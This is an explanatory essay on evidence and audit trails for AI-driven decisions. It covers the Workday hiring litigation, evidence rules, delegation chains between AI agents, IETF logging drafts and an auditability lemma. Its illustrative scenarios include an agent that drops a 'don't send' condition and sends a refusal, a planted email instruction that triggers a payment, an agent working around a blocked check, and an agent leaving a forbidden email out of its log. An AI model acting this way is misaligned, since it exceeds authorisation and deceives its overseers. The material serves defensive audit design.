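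- They asked for Workday's bias-testing data. In May 2026 the court held that attorney-client privilege protected it, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.
- They asked for data on the customers' applicants. CDF Labor Law (2026) quotes the contract under which each customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content. The court held that Workday did not control the data and could not be made to produce it.

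Some employers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, according to Maatman and colleagues. The vendor and the employer can therefore each send an applicant to the other for the data. The court did order Workday to produce its own workforce reports to the government, because Workday uses the same tools on its own applicants.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to dissolve the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its argument that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored or screened them. Workday adds that applicants report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that didn't. This comparison carries some weight, but it could easily miss a moderate effect because most job applications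 fail anyway.

Evidence can also be missing when the records exist. Law360's running list of rulings, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, shows that in January 2026 the judge suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". It also shows that Workday failed to remove the California claims in June and to get an early appeal on the age claim in July. The hearing on the group's future is due on 9 March 2027.

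### Getting a machine's record into evidence

To use a log as evidence, a party must persuade the court to admit it. In American federal courts, the party first authenticates the log by offering enough evidence that it is what the party claims. For a computer record, Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a witness to describe the system and show that it produces accurate results. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person certify this in writing, so an engineer need not attend the trial. Rule 902(14) allows the same for copied files, which an expert usually verifies by comparing hashes. These thresholds are low, and the other side can still argue that the log is wrong.

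The party must also deal with hearsay, the rule against using out-of-court statements to prove that their contents are true. Courts generally don't treat output that a machine generates by itself as hearsay, because no person made a statement. But a note that the mortgage underwriter typed, such as "checked payslips", is a person's statement, so a lender that wants to rely on it usually uses the business records exception. Someone with knowledge must have supplied the information at or near the time of the check, and making such notes must have been the lender's regular practice. A note that the underwriter wrote after the applicant threatened to sue would probably not qualify. If the applicant offers the same note against the lender, courts usually admit it as the opposing party's own statement.

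In English criminal cases, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. This presumption helped the Post Office prosecute branch managers with data from its faulty Horizon system. In 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption.

No existing American rule tests the soundness of a model's conclusion the way courts test an expert's opinion. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence if a party offered it without an expert witness and a human giving the same opinion would have to qualify as an expert. The evidence would need sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments.

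Public comment on the proposal closed on 16 February 2026. The proposal is not in force and could not apply before December 2027, because the Supreme Court must send rule changes to Congress by 1 May for them to take effect that December. Critics worry that it would encourage parties to offer AI conclusions without an expert to cross-examine. Supporters answer that parties can already try this, with fewer checks.

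In the refused mortgage case, the requirements for admitting the log would depend largely on what it was meant to prove. If the lender offered the score to prove that the applicant was likely to default, Rule 707 would apply. If the applicant offered the log to prove that the model recommended refusal and the underwriter accepted within two seconds, the score's accuracy would not matter, and ordinary authentication should be enough.

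### When the records are gone

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. It applies when a party should have kept the evidence for a current or foreseeable lawsuit, the evidence was lost because the party didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the evidence can't be restored or replaced.

| What the lender did | What the court can do under Rule 37(e) |
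|---|---|
| Never recorded what the underwriter looked at | Nothing, because no information was lost |
| Deleted the log on schedule before it could foresee a lawsuit | Nothing |
| Carelessly let the log expire after the applicant threatened to sue | If the loss harms the applicant's case, order measures no greater than needed to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss |
| Deleted the log to keep it from the applicant | Tell the jury to presume that the log was unfavourable, or give judgment against the lender |

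An adverse inference is a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party who lost it. Before the rule changed in 2015, some courts allowed one even when that party was merely negligent. For electronic records, federal courts must now find intent before allowing one. In 2023 a judge in California made that finding against Google in litigation over its app store. Google had left employees to decide whether to save internal chats that otherwise disappeared after 24 hours. The judge told the jury it could infer that the lost chats would have been unfavourable to Google.

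A six-month deletion schedule is therefore safe only until a dispute is expected. If an applicant writes in the fifth month to say that a lawyer is preparing a claim, the lender must stop the deletion. If a vendor runs the scoring model, the lender must also get the vendor to stop deleting records, but it may not have a contract that lets it require this.

Other rules make never creating a record riskier than it looks in the table, where it appears to be the safest choice. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the US Supreme Court held that if an employer has not kept the wage records the law requires, workers can prove their hours by reasonable inference, and the employer must then disprove the inference. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU Court of Justice considered a pay system so opaque that nobody could tell why one person earned more than another. It held that once the claimants showed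 that women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate.

A court in Bologna, Italy, applied similar reasoning to an algorithm in December 2020. Unions complained that Deliveroo's system for ranking riders penalised people who missed booked shifts because of a strike or illness. The company did not show in detail how the ranking worked, and the court found discrimination and awarded the unions €50,000. In each of these cases, though, the claimants had some evidence of their own. If an applicant has only a refusal letter, a missing record may end the case.

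### The EU Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, sets clearer consequences for withholding evidence. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while earlier products remain covered by the 1985 directive. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product without proof of fault. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider, among other things, any ability it has to keep learning after sale.

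Suppose software recommends insulin doses and a patient collapses after taking one. If the patient shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so handing over a million lines of raw logs may not be enough.

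The patient must normally prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage. But the court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, especially because the technology is complex, the patient may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

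A manufacturer that kept no log has nothing to disclose, so the first presumption may not apply, but the second might. The directive's recitals give the example of a product that cannot log its own operation although the law requires it to. For AI in medical devices, the AI Act's logging duty doesn't start until August 2028, so until then a missing log can support the second presumption only if some other safety law required one. The patient could also argue that the missing log is one reason proof is so difficult.

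None of this helps the mortgage applicant, because a refused loan is normally a purely financial loss. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work at all. It also makes manufacturers liable rather than deployers, although a deployer that substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer. The European Commission proposed a second directive that would have let courts order disclosure in fault-based claims over high-risk AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

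### Would keeping fewer records be safer?

A defence lawyer could conclude from these cases that a company is safer when it holds fewer records that a court can obtain. The most damaging allegation against Cigna reportedly came from its own documents, while Workday is in a comparatively good position because so much of the evidence is privileged, in customers' hands or nonexistent. Logs can also become evidence in disputes that have little to do with the original decision. In the copyright litigation between news publishers and OpenAI, a court ordered the company in 2025 to keep chat logs it would have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million logs with identifying details removed.

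But good records have narrowed these lawsuits. Cigna's sworn statement about PxDx helped remove three plaintiffs. UnitedHealth swore that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict in rehabilitation facilities or long-term hospitals, and the plaintiffs had nothing to contradict it, so documents about both stayed out of discovery. Workday could compare 112 employers with nearly 500 others only because it was possible to tell which employers had switched the features on.

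A company without a record of the decision also has to rely on weaker substitutes, such as emails, performance targets and the memories of people who may have left on bad terms. UnitedHealth would probably have faced requests for some of that material anyway, because the plaintiffs want to know its motives. But a record of what each medical director read would address the contract claim more directly than any of that material.

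Whether detailed logs help a company depends largely on what its reviewers do. Timestamps help an insurer whose doctors spend three minutes on each file, but an insurer whose doctors click through files in batches has a reason not to keep them. Voluntary records will therefore tend to be poorest where outsiders most need them, which is a good argument for making some records compulsory. Nobody seems to have measured whether companies with fuller logs pay less in the end. Published lawsuits are a biased sample because complaints that can be settled quickly with a clear record rarely reach court.

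Privilege lets companies withhold some records, and Maatman and colleagues advise them to run bias tests under the direction of lawyers. Favro's *AI Governance* contrasts the Workday ruling with earlier decisions on AI-related data. The protection is limited, because the court relied on Workday's statement that the tests served legal advice, not business purposes, and that it had not given the data to a regulator. A lender's daily approval records serve a business purpose, so the lender would struggle to claim privilege over them. It can reduce its exposure more reliably by keeping a short record of each approval for as long as an applicant could sue, and by deleting bulkier material, such as drafts and debugging logs, on a fixed schedule. It would suspend that schedule when a dispute appears.

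## Where the record of a decision breaks

Even a lender that tries to keep good records may be unable to explain why it refused a loan last year, because no single system holds the whole history. Each step leaves a record in different software, often in a different department or company. An investigator has to join these records using identifiers, such as an application number that appears in both the loan file and the scoring log. If the identifier is missing, both records may survive with no way to show that they belong together.

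Suppose the refused mortgage is application 4471, the letter went out on 3 March, and an investigator works backwards from the letter fourteen months later. Lenders arrange their systems differently, but the records might sit like this:

| Link | Where the record is | Who owns it | What joins it to the link before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Dispatch list | Mailing company | Letter number |
| Downstream action | Rules engine's log | IT department | Application number, number of the triggering event |
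| Human acceptance | Loan file | Lending department | Score number |
| Output | Scoring log | Risk department | Model version, document number, vendor's job number |
| Model version and inputs | Model store, document store, vendor's log | Risk department, lending department, vendor | Version number |
| System approval | Committee minutes, change requests | Risk committee | Policy version |
| Policy | Document library | Credit department | None, because the trail starts here |

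Each log in the table has an owner, but nobody listed there is responsible for the connections between logs. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a study of algorithmic record-keeping based partly on a survey of organisations, notes that how to capture the interactions between parts of a system may need to be decided at the level of the whole organisation.

### From the letter back to the click

The dispatch list gives the investigator a letter number, and the rules engine's log should show what triggered that letter. But the engine may collect every file marked "declined" at midnight and write to those applicants. Its log then shows the file's status but not how the file got it. An underwriter's click, an expired application and a clerk's correction would all look the same in that log.

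The loan file shows which account accepted the AI's recommendation, and when. If four underwriters share one login, the entry proves only that somebody with the password accepted it. A staff rota might narrow down who that was, if the lender still has it.

Acceptance by email causes a worse problem. Suppose the underwriter was travelling and emailed an assistant, "OK to decline 4471", and the assistant clicked to accept the recommendation. The loan file now names the assistant, who had no authority to refuse a mortgage. The real approval is in the underwriter's mailbox, with no score number to show which recommendation the underwriter had read. If the lender deletes emails after a year, the remaining record makes the refusal look unauthorised.

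### From the click back to the policy

The scoring log shows that the applicant scored 631 and that the system recommended refusal. The risk committee had approved a refusal threshold of 620, under which the system would not have recommended refusal. In February an analyst who was worried about arrears raised the threshold to 640 in a settings file, meaning to get sign-off at the next meeting. The threshold is not part of the model, so the model's version number stayed the same. An investigator who checks the version number against the committee's minutes will see that this version was approved and may wrongly conclude that the system stayed within its limits.

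Nobody attacked the system or meant to deceive anyone. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* calls this kind of change "internal drift", in which people update configurations without reviewing their authorization, and permissions go stale as staff change teams. The lender could catch the February change by storing the threshold with every score.

The inputs can change too. If the applicant uploaded a clearer payslip on 5 March and the document store replaced the old file, the investigator would test the extraction model on a document it had never processed. A stored hash of the first payslip would reveal the mismatch, but the investigator couldn't use it to recover the file.

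The extraction tool may have changed as well. It consists of a language model and a prompt, the written instructions that the vendor gives the model. Suppose the vendor rewrote the prompt in late February so that the tool stopped counting overtime, but kept the version number at 3.1. The lender's log would show version 3.1 before and after the change, and the lender would have no record of why the applicant's recorded income was $4,000 lower than it would have been a month earlier.

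The links between the earliest records often depend on how carefully somebody wrote a document. Minutes that record the approval of "the income tool" without a version number could refer to any version. A document library that keeps only the current lending policy can't show what the policy was in March.

### On the vendor's side of the boundary

The vendor's log could settle the overtime question, but someone would have to find the right entry. The vendor identifies each document by its own job number. If the lender's software discarded that number after receiving the income figure, the vendor would have to search by date and amount, assuming it still has the log and agrees to look.

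Before AI agents became common, researchers had already described how responsibility for building and running AI systems spreads across many actors as the systems become more modular. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces this idea to conceptual work such as a 2023 paper by Cobbe, Veale and Singh on algorithmic supply chains. The 2026 paper adds that researchers have still done relatively little to document which organisations depend on which.

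*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a regulated firm may not learn of a risk in its suppliers' technology. A supplier may withhold the information, most likely for commercial confidentiality, or may not know that it has created a risk. The risk may also come from the way two suppliers' products interact, and appear only once the firm uses them together. The overtime change could be an example of the third. Leaving out overtime is a defensible way to read a payslip, and a threshold of 640 may be defensible too, but the vendor couldn't see the threshold and the lender couldn't see the prompt.

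A contract can cover some of this by requiring the vendor to announce prompt changes, return its job numbers and keep its logs for as long as the lender needs them. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends records that a deployer or auditor can verify without privileged access to the provider's systems. It also warns that some model providers hide their models' internal reasoning, so a lender can't get that reasoning through a contract with a company that only builds on such a model. The loss is limited because a model's reasoning is weak evidence.

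FINOS proposes four tiers of logging, from almost no retention for low-stakes uses that people supervise to a comprehensive trail for high-risk financial transactions. One organisation can use different tiers for different applications. This saves money and limits data leaks, but a trail that crosses tiers is only as detailed as its lowest tier. A lender might reasonably treat copying a number from a payslip as low-stakes and log almost none of it, even though a fully logged scoring model then relies on that number.

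Retention periods cause a similar problem. Suppose the vendor keeps its logs for 90 days, the lender keeps its scoring log for six months and its emails for a year, and Regulation B requires the lender to keep the application for 25 months. Each period may be lawful, but the complete trail exists for only 90 days.

### Twelve records at 98 per cent

Tracing the refusal takes about a dozen records. Suppose it takes exactly twelve, and that the lender can retrieve each of them 98% of the time. Every department could truthfully report a retrieval rate of 98%, which sounds good. If the losses are independent, meaning that losing one record makes losing another no more likely, the share of complete trails is:

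0.98¹² ≈ 0.785

If the lender can retrieve each record 98% of the time, about 78.5% of trails are complete. The 98% is an assumption for illustration, and nobody has measured the real rate. If an auditor picks 25 files at random, the chance that all 25 are complete is 0.785²⁵, or about 0.2%. On average, the auditor would find gaps in five or six of them. For 99% of trails to be complete, the lender would need to retrieve each record about 99.92% of the time.

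Real losses are unlikely to be independent, because one cause usually affects many records. For example, a software release might omit the score number from every loan file, or a move to a new document store might drop the old identifiers. One branch might accept recommendations by email while the others don't. When a vendor deletes its logs after 90 days, it deletes them for every applicant.

If each of a file's twelve records can be retrieved 98% of the time, between 76% and 98% of trails will be complete, depending on how much the missing records cluster in the same files. If a storage failure destroys all twelve records for every file from one week of the year, about 2% of files, and nothing else goes missing, 98% of trails are complete. A random sample of 25 files would then have about a 60% chance of containing no gap. If no file loses more than one record, only 76% of trails are complete.

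An auditor who finds 25 clean files may have missed a week in which the lender can't explain any of its refusals. A better sample would include some files from each vendor, branch and software release, and some from just before and after every known change.

Files that people dispute are probably also more likely to have gaps. The standard screens record each step of an ordinary application, but an unusual one is more likely to involve phone calls, emails, manual corrections and a manager's exception. Its applicant may well be more likely to complain, too. A retrieval rate for all files would then overstate how often the lender can answer a challenge.

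### What AI agents add

In the mortgage case, the same software runs in the same order for every applicant, so the lender can work out in advance which records it needs. An AI agent chooses its steps as it goes and may pass work to other agents, so the delegation chain can differ from one application to the next.

Suppose an underwriter tells an agent, "Review application 4471 and draft a decision. Don't send anything until I have read it." The agent is an orchestrator, which means it divides the work among sub-agents. It asks one to check the applicant's income and another to "prepare and send the outcome". The second sub-agent writes a refusal and sends it using a valid credential. The mail system's log and both sub-agents' logs are accurate. But the orchestrator left out the underwriter's condition when it summarised the task, and an investigator who starts from the refusal may never learn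 that the condition existed.

Surapani and colleagues call this the transitive delegation problem. At each step the orchestrator or a sub-agent may compress, change or drop the context, so the final action can be authenticated but no longer connected to what the person authorised. They consider such an action more dangerous than one with no credential, because it passes every formal check.

Authorization records are often incomplete partly because common login and permission systems were designed for simpler arrangements. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind screens that ask whether to let an app use your account, was designed for cases where a person consents at a particular moment and one program then contacts one service. According to *AI Identity* (2026), organisations that apply it to agents unchanged have two bad options. The agent can reuse the person's token, a digital pass that proves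 permission, but then it looks in the log as if the person acted. Or the agent can use a broad, long-lived key, which may not identify anyone.

Sub-agents can also borrow the orchestrator's credential, so that all their requests look to the receiving service as if they came from the orchestrator. Karthik Rampalli described this in a presentation summarised in the minutes of a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Surapani and colleagues also describe the "shadow agent", which an employee sets up without registering it. If it uses a shared key, only that key is visible to other systems.

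Software that checks permissions can lose the chain of delegation even when every agent has its own identity. Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing policy engines typically reduce this chain to its most recent caller. In the mortgage example, the engine would check whether the letter-writing agent may send letters, but not whether the underwriter had allowed this letter.

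Authority can also expire before a task is finished. An underwriter might have agents start a long task at nine and lose lending authority at noon, while the agents keep working until three. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call that was valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. To judge the later steps, an investigator needs to know what authority existed at each one.

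These papers analyse designs and make a good case that delegation chains can break in these ways. They do not measure how often institutions fail, so a bank could not use them to estimate how many of its own chains are broken. Surapani and colleagues reviewed literature. Tallam tested a reference implementation of the proposed architecture's core, which reconstructed the evidence in every trial, but the trials did not involve a working business. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) proposed a tree of linked records that preserves who did what as work passes between agents, and tested the wider system on a simulated purchasing task. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, also by Tallam, mentions preliminary evidence from one company's platform.

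### The fields a delegation record needs

Several of the 2026 papers list what a system should record when one agent passes work to another. The table combines their main suggestions and applies them to the letter that went out too early.

| Field | Entry in the mortgage example | What an investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person and their authority at the time | The underwriter, who may refuse loans up to $500,000 | Whether anyone with authority started the task |
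| Original request | "Draft a decision. Don't send anything until I have read it" | That the underwriter set a condition |
| Task as passed on | "Prepare and send the outcome" | Where the condition disappeared |
| Sending and receiving agents, with versions | Orchestrator, letter agent | Which agent changed the task |
| Permissions passed on, limits and expiry | Read and draft, until 5 p.m. | Whether sending was allowed |
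| Workflow number and number of the calling step | Workflow 902, step 3 | Which request this step belongs to |
| Source of the instruction | The orchestrator | Whether the instruction came from a person, an agent or a document |
| Result of the permission check | Allowed, under rule version 12 | Whether the check failed or never ran |
| Grant for the final action | None | Whether a person approved the sending |
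| Effect, and whether anyone can reverse it | Letter sent, not reversible | What the lender has to put right |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests giving every task one workflow number and recording beside each call the number of the step that made it. These numbers link the records, so an investigator can trace the letter back to the underwriter's request, even if thousands of other tasks were running at the same time.

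The permissions field is useful only if permissions never grow as agents pass them on. Tallam defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of the permissions along its chain, leaving out any that have expired. Suppose the underwriter may read, draft and send. The orchestrator receives permission to read and draft for this task, and the letter agent's own account lets it draft and send. All three share only the permission to draft, so the system should block the letter from being sent. If the system checked only the letter agent's account, it would allow the letter to be sent.

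*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking agents against the same versioned record of authority that a company keeps for its human staff. An investigator could then look up in one place what both the underwriter and the agent were allowed to do on 3 March. The system would also set aside part of any overall limit before each transaction, so that ten agents couldn't each spend $900 at the same moment when their combined limit is $5,000.

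The source of an instruction matters because agents read documents that outsiders wrote. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out the read-only restriction, and the payment tool accepts the sub-agent's valid credential. The payment service can identify the caller, but not that the request came from an email. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes recording that the instruction came from retrieved content, and flagging any request that exceeds the authority of the agent or person who delegated it. Together, those two entries are a strong sign that somebody outside the delegation chain planted the instruction.

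Even a good record has to be updated while the work continues. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one design in which a shared agent keeps its access after a manager withdraws permission, as long as another valid path of authorization remains. This is sensible for an agent that serves several teams, but the record must then show which path each action relied on. Otherwise, an investigator could attribute an action to the wrong manager.

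### Signed delegation and its limits

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) is an early proposal for repairing the chain. It would extend existing login standards so that an agent presents evidence of who the user is, which agent is acting, and what the user has delegated to it. The evidence of delegation is a new token, which the user signs digitally and which specifies conditions such as an expiry time. Before granting access, a service checks that this token refers to a valid user and a properly issued agent.

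This would solve the shared-account problem for agents, since the service could identify both the underwriter and the agent. It would not show what the underwriter had in mind. South and colleagues write that the signature ensures the user "knowingly granted" the listed privileges, but Surapani and colleagues argue that a signature proves that somebody used a key, and that no further cryptography can show the person intended a particular later action.

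Lack of adoption is also a practical obstacle. In April 2026, *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format that carries a verifiable delegation chain. A lender could build a format for its own systems, but the chain would end at the first vendor whose software couldn't read it.

### Two drafts before the IETF

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the more advanced of the two drafts. It explains how to combine existing protocols rather than inventing a new one. Its authors work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. At the July meeting, most speakers on the draft supported it, although one objected that it conflated definitions and another participant doubted that every agent fits its category of "workload", or running software. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted the draft, which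 continues under the name draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The group will now work on the text, but the draft is not yet a standard and its details may change.

The July version requires tamper-evident logs. Each entry must identify the agent, any user or system it acts for, the tool or resource, the requested action, the authorization decision, the time, and a number that links related events. It must also record any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal of access and its cause.

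The draft also requires the agent to tie a click in its own window to a grant from a separate authorization server before the click counts as authorization. An underwriter's "yes" in a chat with the agent would therefore not be enough to send the letter.

Kasselman and colleagues put several hard parts out of scope and leave them to each organisation: the format of its policy, the criteria for complying with that policy, and the process of turning a request in ordinary language into permissions. The mortgage example went wrong in that last process. The standard could enforce a rule against sending, but only after a person or a system had translated "Don't send anything until I have read it" into such a rule.

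*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format. The proposal is an individual submission from March with no working group behind it, and its first version was due to expire on 29 September 2026. Each record has eleven mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action and its outcome. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, so an auditor can detect later changes, but the chain remains unbroken if the agent never records an action.

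None of the eleven fields identifies the person for whom the agent acts. The model's name is optional, and so is the record of a human override, which should identify the operator by a role or pseudonym. When one agent delegates to another, the log must contain a hash of the task description, but recording any constraints is optional. The hash would help an investigator only if a copy of the task description, "prepare and send the outcome", had survived elsewhere.

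Sharif omits this content to protect privacy. The format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit records, so organisations that need them must keep them in a separate system, linked by record number. This reasonably limits who can read an applicant's payslip, but it adds another link that can fail. The draft also recommends keeping records for twelve months for high-risk systems and six months for others. A lender that followed this recommendation could have deleted everything before an investigator arrived at fourteen months.

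Neither draft would repair the older parts of the trail, such as the committee's minutes, the February threshold change or the emailed acceptance. But Sharif's format has an optional field for the policy that governed a decision. A lender could use it to link the agent's log to a version of its lending policy, as long as it numbers each version and keeps the old ones.

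## What a log can and cannot prove

Even if a firm repairs all these links and gives an auditor an unbroken log of everything its AI agent did, what the log proves depends on what the firm claims. If the firm says only "our agent is safe", no log could confirm or refute it.

Zhao sets out a method for turning such statements into claims an auditor can check, and proves some limits on what any auditor can conclude. As with the lender's claim about its March refusals, the firm has to fix the policy version, the scope, which records will be used and who writes them, and the decision rule before anyone reads a record. A firm that chooses the period or the policy version after seeing its log can often find one that makes it look good. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

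Most of this comes from accounting. Before accepting a job under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking statements other than past financial accounts, auditors ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can get the evidence. When auditors check a company's records, they test separately for events that never happened, such as invented sales, and for omissions, such as hidden debts. They call these tests occurrence and completeness.

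### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in some set followed a policy:

- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records include every action in the set, and each action complied.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action in the set broke the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the missing record.

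The third verdict comes from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier framework for judging single actions. The paper argues that an auditor needs to know what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied, who was responsible and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. It also proves that more entries can't make up for a missing field that a policy depends on. If a policy requires approval before each payment and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can check the policy from that log, even if it contains a million payments.

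Context can matter as much as the action itself. In one example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log shows only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the check.

### One claim about a month of emails

In an example Zhao invents, a firm's document agent summarises a folder of files and emails documents to people outside the firm. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". That statement doesn't specify a policy, period or records, so Zhao rewrites it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash before the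 email is sent.

The new claim is narrower than the old one. It leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover several documents for the same recipient. The evidence is three logs, one each from the agent, an authorization server that issues grants, and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings, which include an approval step and let it email any domain | March claim undecidable |
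| B | One email on which all three logs agree | This email complied |
| C | An email with a click in the agent's chat window, a delivery at the gateway and no grant in the server's log | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | An email for which the agent's log names no grant, from an hour for which the server's log is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A signed agent log listing three emails, and a gateway log listing four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

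In state A, the settings show what the agent could do but don't record any emails. In state B, the server recorded a user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later with the same recipient and attachment hash. The auditor can accept this email as compliant, but must still match every other delivery in March to an approval before concluding that the claim is supported.

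In state C, a click under the same user's account preceded an email to a press address. The agent's own interface recorded the click, so a bug that recorded a confirmation whenever somebody closed the window would produce the same log. A grant, by contrast, comes from a server that the agent doesn't control, and this policy ties it to one recipient and one file. If the agent swapped the attachment after the approval, the hash at the gateway would no longer match the grant.

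The user may well have wanted to send that email. The auditor found only that the email lacked the grant that P-7 requires, which does not establish what the user intended or who is legally responsible.

This one email refutes the claim about March, even if five hundred others complied, because the claim was about every email. The firm could make a weaker claim, for example that 99% of its emails complied, but it would then need a reliable count of all of them.

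In state D, the server lost an hour of its log during a storage migration. A grant for the email may have existed and been lost with the log, so reporting a breach of P-7 would be a mistake. Zhao treats the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. An insurer or a loan buyer might find that too generous, since a firm that loses its records avoids an adverse finding. Either could instead use a contract that requires the firm to produce a grant for every email for two years. Losing the hour of log would then break that requirement, whether or not a grant had existed.

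In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email by a route it doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. If the agent sent the email, it broke P-7, because the server holds no matching grant. If a person sent it, the claim doesn't cover it. The gateway could show which of them sent it by recording both the account and the program that sent each email.

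Nian and colleagues describe a partial remedy for cases where there are no logs. Each agent's text carries a faint statistical pattern that lets someone with the key work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method correctly attributed roughly 82% to 87% of tokens, the small units of text that models produce. It can't recover a person's approval, because an approval leaves no pattern in the text.

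### Why the same records can fit two histories

Zhao's central result, a lemma, explains why better analysis can't rescue a poor record. Call a decision rule sound if it answers "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Let w₁ and w₂ be two possible histories of March, and let R(w) be the records the auditor would read if history w had happened. The lemma is:

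If R(w₁) = R(w₂), and the claim is true in w₁ but false in w₂, then every sound rule answers "undecidable".

The proof is that the rule receives the same records in both histories, so it gives the same answer in both. That answer can't be "supported", which would be wrong in w₂, or "contradicted", which would be wrong in w₁, so it must be "undecidable".

For example, suppose that in the first history the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. In the second it also sends c, which has no grant, and leaves c out of its log. The log lists only a and b in both histories, so no auditor or AI system, however capable, could tell from that log alone which history occurred.

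Three conditions for a "supported" verdict follow from the lemma.

The first condition is coverage, which means the auditor needs evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, such as a gateway log of every external email. Suppose instead that the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing any record outside its control. If the claim is already false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, there is a second possible history in which the agent takes that extra action and omits it from its log. The records are the same in both histories, but the claim is false in the second, so the lemma applies.

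The second condition is authorization tied to the details of the action. Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each email's recipient and attachment, but the independent records show only that somebody approved "an email". Those records would look the same if the person had approved a different attachment, so they cannot establish that the person gave the required approval. The same applies if only the agent recorded the approval.

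The third condition is completeness, which an auditor has to check separately from integrity. Signatures and hash chains protect the entries the agent wrote down. If the agent sends a forbidden email and leaves it out of the log, those entries are unchanged, so the log passes every integrity check, just as it would if the email had never been sent.

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. The auditor needs only one authenticated action and a complete grant log that contains no grant for that action. Zhao's three conditions for support are necessary but not sufficient, so a firm could meet them all and still fail to support its claim, for instance if some emails bypass the gateway.

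The same reasoning applies to the mortgage lender. If the mailing company lists 412 refusal letters in March and the loan files show 409 acceptances by underwriters, the lender has three extra letters to explain. An auditor should look for letters with no matching acceptance, which suggest a missing approval, and for acceptances with no matching letter, which raise doubts about whether the refusal went out.

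Real auditors often settle for less than certainty by testing samples and ignoring small errors. Zhao deliberately excludes both practices. An auditor who accepts some risk of being wrong could reach a verdict where a sound rule can't. But to estimate that risk, the auditor needs to know how often the agent leaves things out of its log, which the log can't show.

### How hash chains and signatures work

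Let H be the function that calculates a hash. Finding two inputs with the same code is practically impossible. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's code from the entry and the previous code:

h₁ = H(entry 1)  
h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)  
h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

Suppose somebody later changes the recipient in entry 1. An auditor who recalculates h₁ gets a different code from the stored one and knows something has changed. To hide the edit, they have to replace h₁, which changes h₂, which changes h₃. A computer can do this in a moment for a log of ordinary size, and the new chain will pass the auditor's check.

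A checkpoint prevents this. If the firm gives h₃ to an outside party on 31 March, a chain rewritten in April will end in a different code. The checkpoint protects only the entries made before it, so a firm that makes one a month could still rewrite up to a month of entries.

A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote an entry. The signer uses a secret key to calculate a code from the entry, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the code. An intruder without the secret key can't forge an entry, but the team that runs the agent usually has the key and could sign a rewritten log.

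Suppose the agent sends three emails and records only two. The software builds the chain from two entries, signs both and sends the last code to the outside party, and every check succeeds. Numbering the entries doesn't help if the software assigns a number only when it writes an entry, because the two recorded emails become numbers 1 and 2.

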